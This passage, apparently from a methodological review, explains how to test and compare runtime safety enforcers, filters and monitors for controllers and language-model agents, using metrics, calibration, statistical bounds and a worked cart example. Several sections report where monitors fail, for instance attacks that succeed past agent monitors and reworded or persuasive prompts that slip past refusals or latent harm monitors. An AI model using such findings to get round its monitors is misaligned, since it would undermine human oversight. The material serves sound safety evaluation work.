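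An enforcer that sees the hazard shows how much safety could improve with better detection. Bolla's filter is such a reference because it predicts with an exact copy of the simulator, and no model could predict better. Across eight combinations of controller and tasks, it raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe despite exact predictions. The filter looks only a short way ahead, and sometimes neither the controller's proposals nor the lifts were safe. A learned filter that reached 60% there would be close to the limit for this design, though it would look like a poor detector without the reference.

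### Choose test shifts that break assumptions, and keep them out of tuning

An enforcer's assumptions suggest which shifts to test. Baheri and Wei state four:

- The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This is the Markov assumption.
- Harm is permanent, so an episode that becomes unsafe stays unsafe.
- The agent can always stop safely.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.

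They also assume that the list of possible results for each action is complete and that the environment stays as it was when the logs were made.

A hidden hazard can break the Markov assumption. Suppose that in some episodes a failing disk makes calls misfire more often, and the shield's four facts don't include the state of the disk. After one misfire, another is then more likely, so the chance of a misfire depends on history as well as the four facts. An experimenter could add such a disk to the sandbox, or test a simple distribution shift by raising the misfire rate from 12% to 30%. The third assumption fails for systems that can't simply stop, such as a drone in flight.

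Baheri and Wei's test of the Markov assumption looks only for dependence on the previous state. They also tried a finer test that includes the previous action. After they deleted the record of confirmation from the sandbox, the finer test detected the problem in only 2 of 7 state-action pairs, while the simpler one detected it in 4. In the grid, there was too little data to run the finer test on any pair. They conclude that such tests can refute a choice of facts but can't certify one.

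The test could miss an effect of history large enough to invalidate the certificate. Let η be the largest distance between the outcome probabilities that different histories can produce for the same state and action. Baheri and Wei prove that this dependence on history adds at most Tη/2 to the certified risk over T steps. With ten steps and the sandbox's risk limit of 0.05, η has to be 0.01 or less to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. But random variation alone could produce an apparent distance of up to about 0.20 in the sandbox data.

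Once the experimenter has chosen the shifts, nobody should use them to adjust an enforcer. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning machine-learning models on the test data instead of separate validation data changed the rank of 18 of 40 models. People may be tempted to adjust an enforcer's threshold after a bad result under a shift, but the shift would then no longer be unforeseen.

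The safest arrangement uses separate conditions for building the enforcers, tuning them and running the final test. The tuning conditions can include some shifts, as long as the final test has different ones. For example, designers could tune on a misfire rate of 20% while a colleague chooses the test rates without telling them. If anyone changes an enforcer after seeing the test results, the next test needs new conditions. Baheri and Wei similarly advise using one set of logs to choose which facts a shield tracks and another to certify the shield.

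### Compare enforcers at the same rate of missed hazards

Most enforcers have a threshold that trades missed hazards against false interventions. An enforcer that misses fewer hazards but blocks more safe actions may be better at detecting danger or may just have a stricter threshold. *StepSafe* (2026) addresses this by testing a monitor for language-model agents at two settings and comparing both with a rival, StepGuard. At the stricter setting, attacks succeeded 27.6% of the time and the utility score was 80.0, compared with 32.7% and 78.5 for StepGuard. At the looser setting, attacks succeeded 32.4% of the time and utility was 84.3. Because this attack success rate is almost the same as StepGuard's, the 5.8-point difference in utility is a clearer measure of the monitor's advantage.

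*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets all the thresholds by the same rule. A planner steers a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The filter receives camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action, or would do so if it braked right afterwards.

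The three filters differ in the latent state they read. The first reads the planner's latent state, which is trained without safety labels. The second reads a latent state trained on both prediction and safety labels. The third reads one from a separate network trained only on safety labels.

Each filter scores every action for danger and refuses any that score at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, Mootz and colleagues scored 598 hazards that they hadn't used for training and chose the 11th lowest score. A new hazard of the same kind then has at most an 11 in 599 chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed, which is within the permitted miss rate of 2%.

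| Latent state | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained on prediction and safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

At about the same miss rate, the filter with the separate network refused roughly half as many safe actions. But when Mootz and colleagues permitted a miss rate of 20%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions. An experimenter should therefore compare enforcers at several miss rates, including the one the application requires.

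To explain the difference, Mootz and colleagues divided each latent state and the actions into cells of similar cases. If a cell contains both safe actions and hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell can't refuse the hazards without also refusing the safe actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions in these mixed cells, which is the lowest refusal rate such a filter can have without missing a recorded hazard. It was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent state and 44% to 46% for the separate network. The overlap depends on cell size, and the actual filters can make finer distinctions, so it is useful for comparing latent states but doesn't predict a filter's refusals.

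Mootz and colleagues also trained a reference filter on the true state, including the block's position. It refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the best image-based filter. The true state contains everything needed to predict a collision, so the trained classifier must have used that information poorly. A reference enforcer should therefore compute the danger from the known dynamics where possible, instead of learning to predict it.

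Matching the filters' miss rates on recorded actions doesn't ensure equal safety in use, because the recorded actions were random and the planner's are purposeful. When the planner ran with each filter, it reached 72% of reachable goals with the separate network's filter, 39% with the planner-latent filter and 32% with the third. But 6% of episodes with the separate network's filter ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two. Some of this difference may be because the other filters often stopped the ball before it got far, leaving it fewer chances to hit a wall. The separate network's filter also used a different classifier in this experiment from the one in the table.

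The table also shows how an overall bound can hide a badly missed kind of hazard. The planner-latent filter met the 2% limit overall but missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The overall miss rate is an average weighted by how common each kind of hazard is:

overall miss rate = Σᵢ (share of hazards of kind i) × (miss rate for kind i)

Suppose one hazard in ten involves the block. If the filter misses 15.3% of these and 0.3% of the others, its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 15.3% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 1.8%. The overall rate is low despite the misses on hidden block hazards because most hazards involve the wall, and the filter can predict those from the ball's position and speed.

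Mootz and colleagues used 600 pairs of scenes to confirm that the planner-latent filter could not detect the block. In each pair, only the block's position differed, and the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The planner-latent filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. The separate network's filter got both decisions right in 86% of pairs.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) describes the same averaging problem in chemistry data, where a guarantee over all cases combined left a rare class poorly covered. The remedy is to calibrate each class separately. For an enforcer, this means calibrating separately for each kind of hazard, with at least 49 examples of each to support a 2% limit. An enforcer usually can't identify the kind of hazard at runtime, so it has to apply the strictest of the resulting thresholds to every action.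 The planner-latent filter would then refuse many more safe actions because it can't detect the block.

The mix of hazards can also reverse a ranking. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that read a language model's internal activity with the model's own refusals, at the same false-alarm rate. The refusals caught 4.7% of harmful prompts when attackers used persuasion, and most monitors caught more, up to 26%. But most monitors caught less than the refusals did when attackers merely reworded their requests, where the refusals caught 64.8%. An experimenter could make either method look better by changing the proportions of the two attacks, so the comparison should fix them in advance and report results for each kind of hazard separately.

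## Measuring violations and the cost of preventing them

The experimenter has to summarize thousands of episodes with a few metrics. Which metrics are used can determine which enforcer ranks first, so the experimenter should choose them before seeing any results.

### The basic measures

The most common measure of harm is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Another is the share of steps spent in an unsafe state. These measures can rank enforcers in opposite orders. Suppose enforcers A and B each run for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. A spends 50 steps in an unsafe state in each of 10 episodes, and B spends one step in an unsafe state in each of 100 episodes. A therefore has violations in 1% of episodes and 0.5% of steps, compared with 10% and 0.1% for B. A is better if a single violation is a disaster, but B is better if the harm grows with exposure, as with high blood sugar.

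As with the δ-shield, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. *G-CARB* (2026) proves that the expected harm per episode can exceed a per-action limit α once episodes have at least 1/α actions. With a limit of 5%, this can happen in episodes of 20 actions. If exactly one action in each episode is harmful, every episode involves harm even though only 5% of actions are harmful.

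Measuring the severity of a violation takes more than one number. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates patients whose lactate level should stay below 4 mmol/L. It records the share of time below the limit, the time at or above it, the peak, and the area between the curve and the limit. Ten hours at 4.1 and six minutes at 14 have the same excess area, but a doctor is unlikely to consider them equally serious. One measure of harm can also improve while another worsens. In the diabetes testbed, glucose sometimes became more variable while time in range improved.

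Some severity scores can be above zero without a violation. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), a cart balances a pole, and an episode is unsafe if the pole ever leans more than 9°. The severity score is the average excess over 7°. If the pole leans 8° throughout, the severity is 1° with no violation. If it reaches 10° for one step in 100 and otherwise stays within 7°, there is a violation, but the severity is only 0.03°.

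The choice of episodes to average also matters. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures the average size of violations only over episodes that exceed the cost limit. Used alone, this average can rise even when an enforcer prevents violations. Suppose nine episodes exceed the limit by 1 and a tenth exceeds it by 11, for an average of 2. An enforcer that prevents only the nine smaller violations raises the average to 11. Averaging over all episodes, with safe ones counted as zero, avoids this problem.

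Time to first violation has the same weakness, because a safe episode has no such time. An enforcer that prevents only late violations therefore shortens the average. Plotting the share of episodes still free of violations after each step is better, with halted episodes shown separately because they can no longer have a violation. The plot also shows how much time there would have been for a person to intervene.

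An experimenter can count false interventions by restoring the state before each block, executing the blocked action and checking whether a violation follows. The result depends on what the controller does next. For example, a car heading for a wall is safe only if it brakes at the next step. The definition of a false intervention therefore has to specify which actions follow the blocked one.

False-positive rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per episode. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, counts a false positive for every safe episode with at least one intervention. An enforcer that blocks 1% of actions at random would intervene in about 40% of 50-step episodes, whether safe or unsafe. DreamGuard's safety rate would count each of the unsafe ones as a success, because it accepts any intervention before the episode ends. Comparing an enforcer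 with a random one that intervenes equally often shows how much of its score is due to chance.

Detection scores can't replace measurements of outcomes, because a monitor can score well on detection even when acting on its alarms doesn't help. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose controllers turn images and instructions into movements. Five criteria based on detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. When *RESCUE* instead measured the value of acting on the alarms, none of 15 comparisons favoured a monitor over never intervening, and only 5 favoured it over random alarms at the same rate. The comparisons overlap, so they aren't independent tests, and the results don't show that intervening never helps.

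The most useful measure of task success is the share of episodes that finish the task without a violation. Delay includes both the extra steps an enforcer causes and its computing time per decision. On Heck and colleagues' smaller drone grid, the classical shield handled about 2,700 decisions per second and the online shield about 700, with simulator time included. This difference would hardly matter for a drone that makes ten decisions per second.

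### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that work across different kinds of systems. They studied monitors that watch a perception model, such as a pedestrian detector, and trigger a fallback when they suspect an error. Let S be the total safety score of everything that follows a prediction, and M the total score for progress on the mission. Then

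safety gain: SG = E[ S(with monitor) − S(without) ]

residual hazard: RH = E[ S(perfect) − S(with monitor) ]

availability cost: AC = E[ M(without) − M(with monitor) ]

"Perfect" means the same system with a perception model that makes no errors. In a testbed where the controller is the source of danger, "perfect" can instead mean a controller that acts as safely as possible. E is the average over the situations the system should handle, in practice the test episodes.

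Adding the first two lines cancels the score with the monitor:

SG + RH = E[ S(perfect) − S(without) ]

The right side is the hazard of the unprotected system, so it doesn't depend on the monitor. The monitor removes part of this hazard and leaves the rest.

In the simplest case, S is 1 for an episode without a violation and 0 otherwise, and the perfect system has no violations. If violations occur in a share p₀ of episodes without the enforcer and p₁ with it, then SG = p₀ − p₁ and RH = p₁. For the 3B language model in the file-system sandbox of Baheri and Wei, p₀ was 78.7% and p₁ was zero, so the safety gain was 0.787. With task success as the mission score, the availability cost was 0.033 − 0.387 = −0.354. The cost is negative because the agent completed more tasks with the shield.

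Safety gain can't exceed p₀, so it is comparable only between enforcers tested with the same controller under the same conditions. Dividing it by p₀ gives the share of the hazard that the enforcer removes. Cong and colleagues measure residual risk only on dangerous cases, so it is similar to the share that remains.

Safety gain is also a net figure, so it can hide harm that the enforcer causes. In the paired runs described earlier, Ray's lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 other attacks succeeded only when the gate was in place. The safety gain is 7 in 389, or 1.8%, which makes the gate look nearly inactive even though it changed the outcome of 51 runs. A report should give both the number of attacks prevented and the number that succeeded only with the enforcer.

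### How the definition of harm changes the verdict

Guerin and colleagues tested a safety monitor on a simulated car in a scene where a pedestrian suddenly steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare or noise in the images. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if detected objects appear in implausible ways. The researchers scored the monitor both on whether it caught the object detector's errors and on whether it prevented collisions.

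| What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first definition, which counts detector errors as harm, the monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss. By the second, it prevented only half the collisions and lost 80% of the driving time. The loss is much larger because a false alarm stops the car for the rest of the episode, whereas the first definition counts the same alarm as one bad frame.

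In another test, a drone without navigation had to choose an emergency landing site from an image. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored on whether it rejected unsafe sites, but a gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212 when scored on the safety of the site the drone finally chose. False alarms are dangerous in this test because rejecting a good site may leave the drone with no other, in which case it opens a parachute wherever it is.

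*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compared five monitors using these measures, including one that raised alarms at random. When every missed object counted as harm, the random monitor had the highest safety gain, 0.202, compared with 0.033 for a neural network. When only hazardous misses counted, the neural network had the highest gain, 0.0048, compared with 0.0015 for the random monitor.

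The change of definition can't explain all of this reversal. Redefining harm only changes which alarms count as true or false, so SG + AC, the share of images a monitor rejects, should stay the same. For the neural network it rose from 8% to 77%, so the network evidently behaved differently in the two tests. Naive Bayes, a simpler monitor, rejected 39% both times, so the change of definition could explain why it moved from behind the random monitor to ahead of it. But the scores are consistent with naive Bayes catching only 5 hazardous misses and the random monitor catching 4, far too few to rank them.

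Under the sum rule, SG + RH should be the same for all monitors tested on the same images. In the test that counted every miss, the sum ranged from 0.396 to 0.475, so the monitors can't all have been tested on the same set of errors. Readers can make this check whenever a paper reports both measures.

### A landing monitor on clean and corrupted images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the measures to a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 clean synthetic images of 79 runways, the model was wrong 20.2% of the time. They tested three monitors:

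- A flight-data monitor rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the approved approach.
- An image monitor rejects it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
- A network monitor rejects it if the model's internal values differ from those it had during correct detections.

The safety gain here is the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

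| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors removed almost half the hazard, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting as many at random would have achieved most of that gain. Only the network monitor was clearly better than random rejection. The comparison is a little unfair to the flight-data monitor, which is meant to enforce the approved approach whether or not the model is right.

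Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images in five ways, at three levels each. The flight-data monitor can't detect such corruption, so they tested only the other two. The table shows some of the results.

| Images | Hazard without monitor | Image monitor: gain | Image monitor: cost | Network monitor: gain | Network monitor: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.202 | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
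| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Mild noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Medium noise | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.146 |
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The image monitor rejected every image under both medium and severe noise, since its gain and cost add up to 1 at each level. Its gain was higher and its cost lower under severe noise only because the model got more images wrong. To compare shift levels, it helps to divide the gain by p₀ and the cost by 1 − p₀, which gives the shares of wrong and right images that the monitor rejects.

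Under severe noise, the network monitor rejected 6% of the images that the model got wrong and 46% of those it got right. This is likely because the monitor examines the internal values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when the model misses the runway. The image monitor also performed poorly under medium frosted blur, where it rejected 16% of the images the model got wrong and 22% of those it got right, which is worse than chance.

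Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images to be suitable for safety-critical systems. The researchers scored each image separately, so the study can't show what happens to an aircraft that has no runway position for ten seconds.

### Counting needless blocks

The harmless twins described earlier also give the most precise measure of false interventions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test guards for agents that act on outdated information. An agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to publish it, but the record changes before the agent acts. Publishing the snapshot is unsafe if it has now failed validation, but still fine if only an audit number has changed.

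They built such cases for 16 operations on a real database and compared three guards. An any-change guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it if the record in question has changed. A condition guard checks whether the facts that made the action safe still hold. They tested each guard on 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change.

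| Guard | Unsafe writes | Blocked after a harmless change | Needless blocks, all decisions | Safe completion | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Any change | 0% | 100% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

All three guards would appear perfect if judged only by the number of unsafe writes. The two columns for needless blocks show the same events divided by different totals. The version guard blocked 80% of the actions that followed a harmless change, but these needless blocks were only 36.4% of all decisions. The second figure depends on how common harmless changes are. In a timed test with 16 programs changing the data at once, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.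 The rate among harmless cases describes the guard better, while the rate among all decisions estimates how often it would block needlessly in a particular workplace.

Safe completion also needs careful interpretation, because Zheng and colleagues count an episode as safely completed if the database ends in a valid state, even when another program did the work. The condition guard allowed every safe write, and these writes made up 54.5% of decisions. The remaining 20 percentage points of safe completion must therefore come from cases where the guard blocked the agent and the final state was valid anyway.

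The scripted agent in this test always reported the correct version number, and neither version of the guard let through any unsafe writes. When Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three language models, the guard that used the version number in the agent's proposal let through unsafe writes on 4.9% of decisions, while the guard that used the number recorded by the system let through none.

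The condition guard's precision depends on a complete list of conditions. The researchers added five hazards that weren't on its list, such as a file that another job had started to use, and ran each 20 times. The condition guard missed all five in every run, while the version guard caught the three that changed the record. Without these hidden hazards, the condition guard would have done better than the version guard on every measure except speed, where it was a tenth of a millisecond slower.

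### When no violation occurs

A good enforcer may get through a whole test without a violation, but this doesn't show that its risk is zero. If the true probability of a violation is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, find the p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

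Baheri and Wei observed no harm in 150 episodes with each of seven controllers, which puts an upper bound of 2% on each controller's harm rate. Pooling all 1,050 episodes lowers the bound to 0.29%, but this applies only to the average rate across the seven controllers. If one controller caused harm in 2% of episodes and the others in none, the average would still be 0.29%.

The bound also applies only to the controller and mix of episodes tested. The 7B model caused harm only when attacked, and only 39 of its 150 episodes contained an attack, so the bound doesn't apply if attacks are more frequent. For the attacked episodes alone, the bound is 7.4%. Baheri and Wei's certificate also covers other controllers, but it relies on the assumptions listed earlier, which a simple count doesn't require.

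The experimenter has to fix n in advance, because someone who keeps restarting the test until 150 clean episodes occur in a row will eventually succeed with almost any enforcer. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one violation occurs and 6.3/n if two occur.

Comparing two low violation rates takes far more data than bounding one. About 3,000 episodes without a violation are enough to bound a rate at 0.1%. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% with an 80% chance of success takes about 23,500 episodes per enforcer.

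Weighting violations by severity can make the bound looser still, because general bounds for averages allow for the worst possible spread of losses. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which actions an agent may execute directly, uses such a bound. With 40,000 records, the bound added about 0.010 to the observed risk, so CASEL couldn't certify any limit below 0.014, although the agent's true risk without restrictions was 0.0048.

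### Getting more from the same number of episodes

Running two enforcers from the same starting states with the same random numbers makes the difference between them easier to measure. Suppose enforcer A has violations in 50 of 1,000 episodes and enforcer B in 30. With separate random numbers, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 0.88 points. If the episodes are paired and 25 of them have violations with both enforcers, then 25 have violations only with A and 5 only with B. The standard error falls to 0.54 points because episodes with violations under both enforcers no longer add noise to the difference.

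Pairing works only if each source of chance has its own sequence of random numbers, indexed by step. If the wind and the controller share a sequence, one extra request to the controller changes all the wind that follows. Pairing gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the enforcers, but not of either enforcer's own rate.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for this. If p(x) is the true probability of a set of conditions x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate is

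p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where Fᵢ is 1 if episode i has a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a strong gust occurs in one episode in 1,000, and the enforcer fails in 20% of gusts. The true rate is 0.0002, so 10,000 ordinary episodes would contain about two violations. If the experimenter puts a gust in half the episodes, about 1,000 of the 10,000 have a violation, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is again 0.0002, but with a relative error of about 3% instead of 71%.

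The correction uses only the environment's probabilities. The controller's probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel, so the correction works even for a language model whose probabilities nobody can compute.

The method is weak against kinds of failure that the experimenter didn't anticipate. In this example, an episode without a gust has a weight of about 2, so one violation in calm weather would double the estimate. If the experimenter tested only gusts, the estimate would omit calm-weather violations, and nothing in the result would show the omission. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the test distribution has to include every set of conditions that can cause a failure, which rules out this problem. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also notes that the method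 can fail when the test distribution covers the true one poorly. Including some ordinary episodes in the test distribution is a simple precaution.

Guided search looks for individual failures without estimating how common they are. A program varies the starting state, the hidden parameter or the controller's actions and keeps the variations that bring the system closest to a violation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes such searches, called falsification, from formal proofs of safety and from estimates of failure probability.

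One reproducible failure is enough to refute a claim of zero risk, and the adversarial controller found such failures in two of the sandbox shields. But the number of failures found by adversarial search doesn't measure the failure rate, and a search that finds none may have missed the conditions that cause them. To compare enforcers, the experimenter should allow the same number of search attempts against each one. They can then use the failures found to choose which conditions to oversample in importance sampling.

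### Exact calculation

If the environment is finite and small, the experimenter can avoid sampling error by computing the probability of a violation exactly. The recursion in the first section gives this probability for the worst controller that the enforcer permits. Replacing the maximum over actions with an average, weighted by how often a particular controller chooses each action, gives the probability for that controller.

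When the hazard is hidden, the enforcer's decision depends on its memory as well as the true state, so the calculation has to include both. A grid of 49 cells with three possible hazard positions and an enforcer that rounds its belief to one of 21 levels has 49 × 3 × 21 = 3,087 combinations, few enough to compute easily. Heck and colleagues computed the lowest achievable risk in every state of their models in under a second per model, and their largest model had 87,000 states.

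Simulation is still a useful check, as in Baheri and Wei's grid, because a large gap between the simulated and exact risks would suggest a programming error. Exact results can establish that one enforcer is safer than another in the environment as written, even for events too rare to sample, but not that the environment's probabilities resemble those anywhere else.

### A reporting format

For each level of shift, the report should plot the share of episodes with a violation against the share of safe actions blocked, with a curve for each enforcer drawn by varying its threshold. *CASEL* includes a similar graph of the average loss from directly executed actions against the share of actions executed directly. In that graph, ranking actions by probability of failure times consequence halved the area under the curve compared with ranking by uncertainty alone. The area shouldn't replace the graph,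 however, because it doesn't show whether curves cross.

Each curve should also show the threshold that the designer chose on unshifted data. If the shift moves this point along an otherwise unchanged curve, a new threshold would restore performance. If the whole curve gets worse, the enforcer distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones less well than before, and changing the threshold cannot restore the original performance.

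A table with a row for each type of hazard should accompany the graphs, since failures can vary by type. In *OSGuard*, for example, they were unevenly spread across the types of safety condition. The table should list the number of test cases, how well the hazard is hidden, the share of violations prevented, the share of tasks completed without a violation, and the median and 95th percentile delay.

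Benchmarks that report average cost should also report the cost of the worst episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common definition of safety as a limit on expected cost, but points out that this doesn't limit the cost of every run. For example, if 90 of 100 episodes cost 10 and the other 10 cost 100, the average is 19, which is within a limit of 25. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) therefore also measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 in this example, and call a controller tail-safe only if that average is within the limit too.

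The report should also identify the worst controller and the worst value of the hidden parameter. Picking the worst of many noisy results overstates the violation rate, though. If an enforcer has a true violation rate of 2% in each of 20 conditions and is tested for 100 episodes per condition, there is a 65% chance that at least one condition will show an observed rate of 5% or more. Rerunning the worst condition with new random seeds gives a less biased estimate.

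Each rate needs a confidence interval that reflects how the experimenter collected the data. Twenty runs of the same task aren't twenty independent tests, since they may all fail for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues therefore computed their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole types of task instead of individual decisions. This method fails when there are no violations, because every resample also has none and the interval has zero width. The experimenter should then report the count and an upper bound, such as "0 of 150 episodes, at most 2%".

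## A small testbed worked through with numbers

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A cart delivers parcels by a short route worth 10 points or a long route worth 6. The short route is sometimes icy, but neither the controller nor the enforcer can observe the ice. The controller always proposes the short route. The enforcer, here called a gate, either allows this or sends the cart by the long route, where it never falls.

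On the short route, the cart falls with probability 0.001 when the road is dry and 0.30 when it is icy. Before each trip, a sensor gives the gate one reading. In the original conditions, 2% of trips have ice, and the sensor raises an alarm on 90% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones. Each trip is a separate episode, and a fall is the only violation. The cart earns the value of its route even if it falls, so the value earned depends only on how often the gate diverts the cart, and the fall rate measures only harm.

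The comparison has five enforcers:

- No enforcement allows every trip.
- Always blocking sends every trip the long way.
- The sensor gate blocks the short route whenever there is an alarm.
- The fixed belief gate computes the risk of a fall from the reading and the original probabilities, and blocks above 1%.
- The informed belief gate does the same with the current probabilities.

The testbed has three settings. "More ice" raises the share of icy trips to 20%. "Weak sensor" also has 20% icy trips, but the sensor detects only half of them. Its false-alarm rate stays at 10%.

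### From probabilities to decisions

There are four kinds of trip, with or without ice and with or without an alarm. The probability of each is the chance of that road condition times the chance of that alarm reading under that condition. In the original setting, for example, ice without an alarm has a probability of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002.

| Kind of trip | Original | More ice | Weak sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
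| Ice, alarm | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Ice, no alarm | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Dry, alarm | 0.098 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Dry, no alarm | 0.882 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A belief gate needs the risk of a fall given the reading. In the original setting, this is

no alarm: (0.002 × 0.30 + 0.882 × 0.001) / (0.002 + 0.882) = 0.17%

alarm: (0.018 × 0.30 + 0.098 × 0.001) / (0.018 + 0.098) = 4.7%

Both belief gates therefore allow the short route when there is no alarm and block it when there is one, exactly like the sensor gate. The fixed belief gate does this in every setting, because it keeps using the original column. The informed gate repeats the calculation with each new column:

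| Risk of a fall on the short route | Original | More ice | Weak sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After no alarm | 0.17% | 0.91% | 3.7% |
| After an alarm | 4.7% | 20.8% | 16.7% |

With more ice, the risk after no alarm is still just under 1%, so the informed gate makes the same decisions as before. With the weak sensor, the risk is above 1% whether or not the alarm sounds, so the gate blocks every short trip.

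### Falls and route values

Without enforcement, the fall rate in the original setting is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00698. In the other two settings it is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.0608.

With the sensor gate, the cart can fall only on trips without an alarm:

original: 0.002 × 0.30 + 0.882 × 0.001 = 0.00148

more ice: 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.001 = 0.00672

weak sensor: 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.001 = 0.0307

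Each alarm lowers the route value by 4 points, the difference in value between the routes. Alarms occur on 11.6%, 26% and 18% of trips, respectively, so the average values are 10 − 4 × 0.116 = 9.54, 10 − 4 × 0.26 = 8.96 and 10 − 4 × 0.18 = 9.28. Each cell below gives the fall rate, then the average route value.

| Enforcer | Original | More ice | Weak sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00698, 10.00 | 0.0608, 10.00 | 0.0608, 10.00 |
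| Always block | 0, 6.00 | 0, 6.00 | 0, 6.00 |
| Sensor gate | 0.00148, 9.54 | 0.00672, 8.96 | 0.0307, 9.28 |
| Fixed belief gate | 0.00148, 9.54 | 0.00672, 8.96 | 0.0307, 9.28 |
| Informed belief gate | 0.00148, 9.54 | 0.00672, 8.96 | 0, 6.00 |

When the sensor weakens, the sensor gate's fall rate rises more than fourfold, but its route value also rises, from 8.96 to 9.28, because the gate now allows an extra 8% of all trips, all of them icy. A reference gate that detected every icy trip would block only those trips and earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.20. The sensor gate exceeds this value only because it allows carts onto the ice.

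Merging the two measures into one score could hide the problem. If a cart that falls earns nothing, the sensor gate scores 8.89 with more ice and 8.97 with the weak sensor, so the weak sensor still looks like an improvement. Each fall would have to lower the score by more than 0.32 / 0.024 = 13.3 points to reverse the ranking of the two settings.

The informed gate isn't always the best choice either. Blocking a trip loses 4 points, so it is worthwhile only if the risk of a fall multiplied by the penalty for one is more than 4. For trips without an alarm in the weak-sensor setting, the risk is 0.0375, so the penalty would have to be more than 4 / 0.0375, or about 107 points. The 1% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 400 points. If a fall does only minor damage, such as scratched paint, closing the short route is a mistake even though the gate's probabilities are correct.

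### Which settings tell the gates apart

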